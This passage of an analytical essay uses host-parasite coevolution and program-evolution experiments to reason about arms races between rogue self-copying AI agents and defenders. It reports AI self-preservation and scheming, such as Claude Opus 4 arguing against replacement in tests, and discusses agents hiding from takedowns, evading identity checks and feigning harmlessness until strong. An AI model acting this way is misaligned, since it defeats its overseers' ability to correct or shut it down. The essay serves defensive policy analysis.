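*What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes a test, published by Paterson and colleagues in 2010, of whether the virus phi-2 evolves faster when its bacterial host evolves too. In one treatment, the virus and host evolved together. In the other, the researchers separated the viruses from their hosts at each transfer and gave them bacteria from the original frozen stock, so the viruses always faced unevolved bacteria. The viruses that faced evolving bacteria diverged genetically from their ancestor about twice as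 far as the others did. Experiments with *E. coli* and another virus, Qβ, gave a similar result.

Poullain, Gandon and colleagues (2008) found in *The Evolution of Specificity in Evolving and Coevolving Antagonistic Interactions* that viruses facing evolving bacteria became able to infect more types of host, while those facing bacteria that did not evolve grew faster. A rogue AI lineage that faced a single unchanging defence might likewise become very good at getting past it but remain easy to catch by other means.

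### Why escalation slows

Escalation stops if one side runs out of useful mutations. In a full cycle of the arms race, bacteria evolve resistance and viruses overcome it. In most early experiments, with *E. coli* and various viruses, the race ended after half a cycle to one and a half cycles, as Koskella and Brockhurst (2014) explain in *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*. In these experiments, the bacteria always ended up with resistance that the viruses never overcame. The biologists Lenski and Levin argued that bacteria have more evolutionary potential because many different mutations can alter the molecules to which a virus attaches.

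The supply of variation can therefore decide who wins a race even when both sides' lives are at stake. Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022) likewise write in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution* that the relative amount of genetic variation strongly affects which side has the advantage.

Races between *P. fluorescens* and phi-2 last longer, but Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, found that escalation slowed over time while fluctuation continued and became more important. They attribute this to growing trade-offs, because the more viruses a bacterium could resist, or the more bacteria a virus could infect, the more it lost in other ways.

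*Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (2025) concludes that short experiments often show escalation, while longer ones often show a shift to fluctuation. It also describes a six-month study of viruses from the leaves of eight horse chestnut trees. The viruses were best at infecting bacteria from the same time or the recent past, as one would expect in a fluctuating race. A few months of escalation between rogue agents and defenders would therefore be weak evidence that the escalation would continue.

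The environment also affects how bacteria and viruses coevolve. Brockhurst and colleagues point out that *P. fluorescens* and phi-2 escalate in a nutrient-rich liquid but fluctuate from the start in soil. This may be because resistance reduces a bacterium's fitness more where food is scarce, or because bacteria and viruses meet less often in soil.

Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, compared six populations in a nutrient-rich liquid with six in a liquid that had a tenth of the nutrients. From each population they took 120 bacteria and 120 viruses, collected at six dates, and tested all 14,400 combinations. Five of the six populations in the rich liquid escalated, compared with two of the six in the poor one. Extra food may have reduced the fitness bacteria lose by being resistant, but it also supports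 larger populations, in which bacteria and viruses meet more often. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, tested the effect of encounters more directly. The two species fluctuated in soil that was left undisturbed or stirred once a day, but both escalated when the researchers shook the soil in water continuously. Shaking probably also released nutrients, but adding nutrients to ordinary soil did not cause escalation, so more frequent encounters are the likelier explanation.

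This result supports the reasoning behind the rare-enemy principle. A bacterium that meets more viruses gains more from resisting many types of virus, and viruses then need a broader host range to infect it. In Gómez and colleagues' simulations, viruses kept evolving to infect more types of bacteria even when encounters were so rare that the bacteria's resistance only fluctuated. The researchers suggest that a virus that seldom meets a host is under strong selection to infect it when it does.

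None of these experiments varied what each side stood to lose. An infected bacterium dies, and a virus that never infects one leaves no descendants, so both have their lives at stake. Brockhurst and colleagues think selection is about equally strong on both sides in most host-parasite pairs.

### Hosts and parasites made of code

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) describes similar experiments with programs in Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for processor time. A host program gets the resources it needs to reproduce by computing at least one of nine logic functions. The simplest functions take one basic operation, and the most complex, EQU, takes five. A parasite program can infect a host only if it computes at least one of the functions that the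 host computes. It then takes 80% of the host's processor time to copy itself.

Hosts gained nothing extra for computing harder functions, yet EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. A host could escape its parasites by switching to a function they did not compute. Individual parasites often computed four or five functions, including some that most hosts had already abandoned, so returning to an old function was dangerous. Instead of cycling among a few simple functions, hosts had to find new ones, which were usually harder.

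Zaman and colleagues call this a "memory" of earlier hosts. To test its importance, they repeatedly picked a single host that could resist the current parasite and then a single parasite that could infect that host. This removed most of the advantage of being able to infect earlier hosts. The hosts became no more complex than those that had evolved without parasites.

Defenders who kept all their old detection rules would have a similar memory, which might favour rogue agents with more complicated new tricks.

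Zaman and colleagues also tested whether it mattered that the parasites evolved in response to the hosts they were infecting. In one treatment, they kept the mix of parasite types fixed as it was halfway through an earlier run. In another, they replayed the parasites' changes from an earlier run, regardless of what the new hosts did. Hosts in both treatments became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites evolved in response to them. The replayed parasites died out in 30 populations, compared with 12 of the original 50. A security company that updated its tools every month without studying current rogue agents would be a little like the replayed parasites.

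Mutations that switched a host from one function to another in a single step were also over ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved alone. Pressure from an opponent can therefore increase a lineage's evolvability as well as its defences.

Parasites in Avida have more at stake than their hosts. An infected host keeps 20% of its processor time, but a parasite without a host has none, because parasites cannot draw energy directly from the environment, as *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains. The life-dinner principle would therefore favour the parasites. So would their faster evolution, since the first parasites had generations about a third as long as their hosts' and twice as many mutations per copy. Yet the parasites died out in 12 of 50 runs. This is weak evidence against the principle, because infected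 hosts lost the same 80% of their processor time in every run and extinction does not show which side adapted faster.

### Programs that a language model improves

Mutations in Avida are random, whereas a rogue agent could choose its edits. In *Digital Red Queen* (January 2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues had a language model propose the changes. The programs, called *warriors*, competed in Core War, a 1984 game in which they fight inside a simulated computer. In these experiments, the computer's memory had 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and any warrior could overwrite any cell. A warrior can kill an opponent by placing in its path an instruction that ends any process that runs it. Some warriors scatter such instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for opponents before they strike.

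Each run began with one warrior. In every round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini proposed modified programs, and the researchers' software tested them in simulated battles. It grouped the programs by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best in each group so that promising but unusual designs would survive. The winner of the round joined the list of opponents, and the goal of the next round was to find a warrior that could beat everything on the list.

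As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran a single round against each of 294 human-designed warriors, evolving a program specifically to beat each one. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human designs, but the average evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% on its own. Programs that the model wrote without any evolution did much worse, beating 1.7% on average.

The researchers then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human designs. On average, winners from later rounds beat or tied with more of these designs. One evolved warrior beat 80% of them and tied with another 4%. As with the viruses, warriors became generalists when their opponents changed and specialists when the opponent stayed fixed.

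Winners from separate runs also came to perform more alike, although their code remained as varied as before. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. If rogue lineages converged in the same way, defenders might do better to look for shared behaviour than for shared code.

Exposure to old opponents mattered in Core War too. Kumar and colleagues counted cycles in which one warrior beat a second, the second beat a third and the third beat the first, as in rock-paper-scissors. There were 77% fewer of these cycles when new warriors had to face all previous winners instead of only the latest.

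The warriors that did best tended to run many processes. An opponent has to stop every process to win, just as defenders have to delete every copy in a rogue lineage. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread over more of the memory did better.

Change slowed in later rounds, partly because of the experiment's design. Old winners stayed on the list of opponents but could not adapt. The newest winner was one of two opponents in round 2 but one of ten in round 10, so each new opponent changed the task less than the one before. In a real race, old opponents would adapt or disappear, so change might not slow in the same way.

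The language model also did less planning than a rogue agent could. It received a program and instructions to improve it, but no information about earlier battles. The experiment therefore shows what selection can do with well-informed mutations. An agent that could study why its last version failed might improve faster.

In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) trained an attacker and its opponents at the same time in a simpler game. The attacker sent units across a grid towards four defenders, who tried to survive. After 500 games, the attacker threatened both sides of the grid at once in 94% of games, and the defenders spread out to meet such threats in 93%. When each trained against an opponent that acted at random, these figures were 14% and 13%. Learning opponents pushed each other towards better tactics, much as evolving bacteria speed up the evolution of viruses.

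Neither experiment tests the life-dinner principle, which applies when one side has more to lose than the other. Hill's game is nearly *zero-sum*, meaning one side gains about as much as the other loses. In Core War, a battle between two warriors is worth two points, spread evenly over its length, and the warriors alive at each moment split that moment's points. If one dies halfway through and the other survives to the end, the survivor scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. The same rule applies to both, so they have equal stakes.

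### An experiment with unequal stakes

To test the principle, researchers would have to change how much one side loses by failing and keep everything else the same. Avida would suit such a test because the parasites' 80% is only a setting. Let *s* be the share of processor time that an infected host loses, and *f* the share of its life that an average host spends infected. If reproduction is proportional to processor time, hosts reproduce at 1 − s·f times the rate of healthy ones. A mutation that reduces *f* by 1% then raises a host's reproduction by the proportion

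0.01 · s·f / (1 − s·f)

Three settings would separate the size of a loss from how often it happens.

| Setting | Processor time lost when infected (*s*) | Time spent infected (*f*) | Gain from a 1% cut in *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and occasional | 20% | 25% | 0.05% |
| Severe and occasional | 80% | 25% | 0.25% |
| Moderate and frequent | 40% | 50% | 0.25% |

Selection on hosts is almost five times as strong when occasional infections are severe as when they are mild. If the life-dinner principle holds, hosts should adapt faster when infections are severe, making them harder for parasites to infect. Selection is just as strong when infections are frequent but moderate, each doing half as much harm as a severe one. If hosts adapted as fast to frequent, moderate infections as to occasional, severe ones, the harm from each infection would matter only through its contribution to the total.

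Parasites that took more processor time would normally copy themselves faster, so the software should let them use 20% of an infected host's time in every setting and waste anything more that they take. Researchers would also have to add or remove parasites at random to keep *f* constant as the hosts improved. They could first keep the parasites from evolving, to measure how fast the hosts adapt, and then let both sides evolve. Time-shift tests on saved programs would show how much each side had improved.

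Core War would need a larger change. In *Digital Red Queen*, a new program replaces an old one in its group whenever it scores higher, however slightly, so multiplying one side's scores by ten would change nothing. For stakes to matter, the number of copies a program leaves would have to depend on the size of its score.

Researchers could then evolve separate populations of hunters and fugitives, with the same language model proposing the same number of changes for each. A fugitive that lost a battle would leave no copies. A hunter that failed would lose 10% of its expected copies in one version of the experiment and all of them in another. Separately varying the number of battles each program fights would test the rare-enemy principle. The programs could not escape, because they run only on Core War's simulated computer.

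The same game could test how planners respond to stakes. Before each battle, researchers could tell a language model how many points it would lose by failing and give it a limited number of attempts to improve its program. It could exchange unused attempts for points. Starting every battle with the same two programs would rule out selection, because no changes would carry over. A model with more to lose should then use more of its attempts, and researchers could check whether the extra effort raised its chance of winning as much as the Tullock contest predicts.

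## Can defenders change the stakes?

In an experiment with programs, researchers can choose how much each side loses by failing. Defenders who face real rogue agents have less control, but they can influence what an agent loses when they catch it and what a company loses by missing one. They can also cause losses that agents can't avoid by hiding, and decide whether to pursue every agent or leave some alone.

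### Giving agents less to lose

An agent that plans has less reason to hide if it loses less by being captured. Suppose an agent values staying free at 10 and deletion at 0, and faces a defender with a stake of 1 and the same costs of effort. In the Tullock contest, the agent stays hidden 91% of the time. If defenders stored captured agents instead of deleting them, and the agent valued storage at 4, its stake would fall from 10 to 6. The agent would then put in 11% less effort, the defender would put in about 50% more, and the agent would stay hidden 86% of the time.

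Anthropic has made a promise of this kind to its own models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it committed to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. One reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it misbehaved when the scenario left it no acceptable way to object. Anthropic did not promise to act on what models said in the interviews. But when it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users and gave it a newsletter (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). It did not commit to doing the same for every later model.

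These promises protect models, not the agents that people build on them. An agent made of a few text files would still lose those files if a hosting company wiped its server. Storing them would cost very little, since a million agents of 50 kilobytes each would fill only 50 gigabytes. *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* (yass, 2024) recommends keeping every copy of potentially powerful agents, so that people can later reward those that cooperated. Deleting agents gives them more reason to deceive people and escape, even at great risk of exposure.

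Some researchers would go further and pay misaligned AIs to cooperate. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting power. Such an AI can expect a more capable model to replace it soon, perhaps one with different goals, so a deal may be its best option. It might reveal its misalignment or report security flaws. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. The foundation is necessary because an AI is not a legal person and cannot sue a developer that breaks the deal.

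An offer of this kind could also reach agents that have already escaped. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests a sanctuary for those that would rather retire on an allowance than try to take over. Under the *Model Amnesty Project*, a 2025 proposal, people would agree not to switch off an independent AI that revealed itself, obeyed the law and accepted limits on copying itself. They would still switch off any they found that had not come forward.

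Amnesty works less well if captured agents also get good terms. Suppose the agent in the example values amnesty at 7. If capture means deletion, it should surrender once its risk of capture exceeds 30%. If capture means storage, which it values at 4, it should hold out until the risk exceeds 50%. Storage makes the agent hide less carefully but also less willing to surrender, unless defenders reserve the better treatment for agents that surrender.

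Agents may not believe such offers, because developers often deceive models in safety tests. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours payments that an AI can verify immediately and that people cannot take back. Evidence on how models respond is limited. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which researchers let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked, sometimes with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the deal more than 75% of the time, but the money had no more effect on its behaviour than the chance to raise its objection with Anthropic staff. The article also warns that paying models for evidence of their own scheming could encourage them to scheme and keep the evidence.

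A deal may not last as an agent becomes more capable. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models exchange between people and an AI that does not care about them. In the model, exchange can keep people above their baseline only while the AI's independence from them stays below a threshold. If the AI has strong bargaining power, people fall below the baseline even when the AI depends on them completely. A rogue agent that pays for its own servers is already fairly independent, so it may have little to gain from a deal.

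Selection can also limit what an amnesty achieves, because only the agents that refuse it keep copying themselves. Suppose defenders offer amnesty to 1,000 rogue copies, and 900 accept and stop copying themselves. The 100 that refused are now the whole rogue population. If they double in number every four weeks, there will be 1,000 again after about 13 weeks. If refusal is heritable, hardly any of the new copies will accept a second offer.

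Defenders would still gain 13 weeks, and agents that surrendered might help find the rest. The offer could do more good earlier, while developers still control their models. A model that would rather negotiate than escape doesn't start a rogue lineage, and models that refuse don't multiply as a result, because developers decide which models to copy.

### Making defenders pay for failure

Liability makes a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others, which reduces free riding. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial reason to look for risks and build protections before releasing a model.

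American politicians were arguing about such rules in the autumn of 2026. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Trump administration preferred lawsuits under existing law to new regulation. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. But the main US law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that no one might be liable under existing law when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

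Two proposals in Congress would fill this gap differently. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, and would extend this liability to the operators of agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The CLAIM Act, a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

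Whether a developer is liable for all harm or only for carelessness matters for new kinds of protection. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $1 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm, but courts do not yet expect anyone to take it. A developer liable for all harm saves $2 million by taking the precaution, while one liable only for carelessness saves nothing.

Very large harms weaken both kinds of liability. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable", because the courts would no longer function or because no company or insurer could pay. Suppose a company with $10 billion of assets creates a 1% chance of $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $100 million. Halving the risk for $200 million would save the world $5 billion in expectation but the company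 only $50 million, so the company would not do it.

Liability also works only if there is someone to sue. By definition, no responsible person can stop a rogue agent, and its victims may not know who released it or which model it uses. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law must first be able to connect each AI's actions to a human, and compare this to the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

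A duty to respond avoids some of these problems because it can apply before anyone has proved who caused the damage. Suppose a hosting company would earn another $300 from a rogue agent's server. If ignoring a report about the agent carried a 5% chance of a $10,000 fine, the expected fine would be $500, and the company would do better to investigate and delete the agent. If the duty covers only agents a company knows about, it can backfire, because the company may choose not to look for them. Large fines may also lead companies to cut off honest customers after weak reports.

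Pooling can raise defenders' effective stake without fines. In the earlier example, an agent with $1,000 at stake faced 1,000 victims who would each lose $1,000. Deciding separately, the victims spent $250 in total and lost half the time, so each had an expected loss of $500. A pool that counted all their losses would spend about $998, or $1 per victim, and lose only one time in a thousand, cutting each victim's expected loss to about $1. But victims could free ride by staying out, so the pool may need a compulsory levy.

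Stronger defences also select more strongly for agents that hide. In the example of a thousand rogue copies, takedowns caused 50 of 250 weekly losses, or 20%. If better-funded defenders deleted 200 copies a week and the other 200 losses stayed the same, takedowns would cause 50% of losses. By the share-of-deaths rule, selection for hiding would be two and a half times as strong.

### Losses that hiding cannot prevent

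Defenders could weaken selection for better hiding by causing more losses that don't depend on how well an agent hides. In McLean and colleagues' lifespan model, deaths from causes other than predation weaken selection on the prey's ability to escape. For rogue agents, those causes might include an end to free computing or an identity check for every customer, even those who don't look suspicious.

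Suppose a new identity check removes 250 rogue copies a week, on top of the 250 already lost, and no copy can do anything to avoid it. Takedowns now cause 10% of losses instead of 20%. A copy 10% less likely than the others to be caught in a takedown used to last 2% longer on average. With the check, it lasts only 1% longer, so selection for better hiding is half as strong.

The result changes if some copies can pass the check and their descendants inherit the ability.

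| Situation | Losses to takedowns | Losses to the check | Other losses | Share of losses that better evasion could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 0 | 200 | 20% |
| Check that no copy can avoid | 50 | 250 | 200 | 10% |
| Check that some copies can avoid | 50 | 250 | 200 | 60% |

A check that agents can dodge creates more selection for evasion than no check. Choosing accounts to check at random would solve only part of the problem. Agents could not avoid a check by looking innocent, but some might still be better than others at passing it.

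A limit on free computing has a similar drawback. Agents that could not pay would disappear however well they hid, but agents better at getting money would survive. If stealing were the easiest way to get money, the limit would favour agents that steal.

Even so, the losses themselves may matter more than their effect on selection. Suppose the population can make at most 300 new copies a week for every thousand it has. If it loses 250 per thousand each week, it grows by 5% a week. If it loses 500, it shrinks by 20% a week, and after ten weeks about a tenth of it is left. A check that works for ten weeks before any agent learns to pass it could do a lot of good, although honest customers would have to go through it too.

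### Removing some agents or all of them

Incomplete takedowns can favour agents that are hard to delete, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Some people therefore argue that the worst response to self-copying agents would be to make copying harder until their numbers fell, but stop before they reached zero. Defenders shouldn't use a measure in a particular environment unless they are reasonably sure it will remove every such agent there.

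Suppose 10 of 1,000 copies can survive a type of search that deletes 90% of the others each time. After one search, 109 copies are left and 9% of them are resistant. After a second, about 20 are left and about half are resistant. The survivors are hardier on average, but there are still only 10 resistant copies.

The searches have made matters worse only if the copies compete for victims. If there are only enough victims to support 1,000 copies, deleting the vulnerable ones makes room for the 10 resistant ones to multiply. If victims are plentiful, the resistant copies would have multiplied just as fast without the searches. On this view, clumsy agents might be useful, because they would use up the easiest money before more capable agents arrived.

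The opposing case is that early action keeps resistant agents from appearing at all. Suppose a population replaces a quarter of its copies each week, and one new copy in 10,000 has a change that lets it survive the search. A population of 1,000 would then produce a resistant copy about once every 40 weeks, while a population of 100,000 would produce two or three a week. The first rogue agents might also be nearly identical, in which case the few that survived a measure that deleted most of them would have escaped by chance, not because they were more resistant.

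Waiting for a perfect method also gives the agents time to multiply. A population that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks, so a method that then deleted 99.9% of it would leave about as many copies as there were at the start. Partial action therefore makes most sense while agents are few and alike. Once they are numerous and varied, defenders have more reason to prepare several measures and use them together. If one copy in a thousand can survive each of two measures, and surviving one makes a copy no more or less likely to survive the other, only about one in a million survives both.

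Complete removal also has to cover backups and people who might release the agent again, as Emotet's operators did with their malware.

### Sparing harmless agents

If defenders deleted only agents that did harm, being harmless would help an agent survive. Whether harmless agents would take over depends on how much income they gave up. Suppose that each week harmful agents lose 15% of their number to unpaid bills, 5% to takedowns and 5% to crashes, for a total of 25%. Harmless agents earn less, so they lose 25% to unpaid bills and 5% to crashes, for a total of 30%. Harmful agents would still become a larger share of the population. To reverse this, defenders would have to take down more than 10% of harmful agents a week, or more than 13% if they also deleted 3% of harmless agents by mistake.

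Defenders would need fewer takedowns if agents had better opportunities for honest work. Theft and fraud are a small part of the economy compared with voluntary trade, so an agent that is good at useful work might earn more by selling it than by stealing. For defenders to select for harmless agents, harmlessness would also have to be heritable, and defenders would have to recognise harm when it occurred. If they couldn't, they would favour agents whose harm was hard to notice, such as those that took a little from each of many victims.

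Arbel and colleagues propose a legal setting in which an AI that caused harm would lose resources. AIs would run special companies owned by people, and these companies would hold the money and computing power the AIs needed. A company that caused harm would pay damages. Badly run companies would run out of both resources and fail, leaving those whose AIs pursued consistent goals and responded to penalties. Because this process selects for responding to penalties, it keeps harm low only when courts detect the harm and set damages high enough.

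Tolerance is riskier when agents can plan. An agent could behave well while it was weak and stop once defenders could no longer delete it, and selection would not have removed it in the meantime. A large tolerated population would also give harmful variants more chances to arise. The *Model Amnesty Project* proposes to limit both dangers by restricting how far an agent may copy or improve itself and by letting authorities pause it, though an agent they could actually pause would no longer be rogue.
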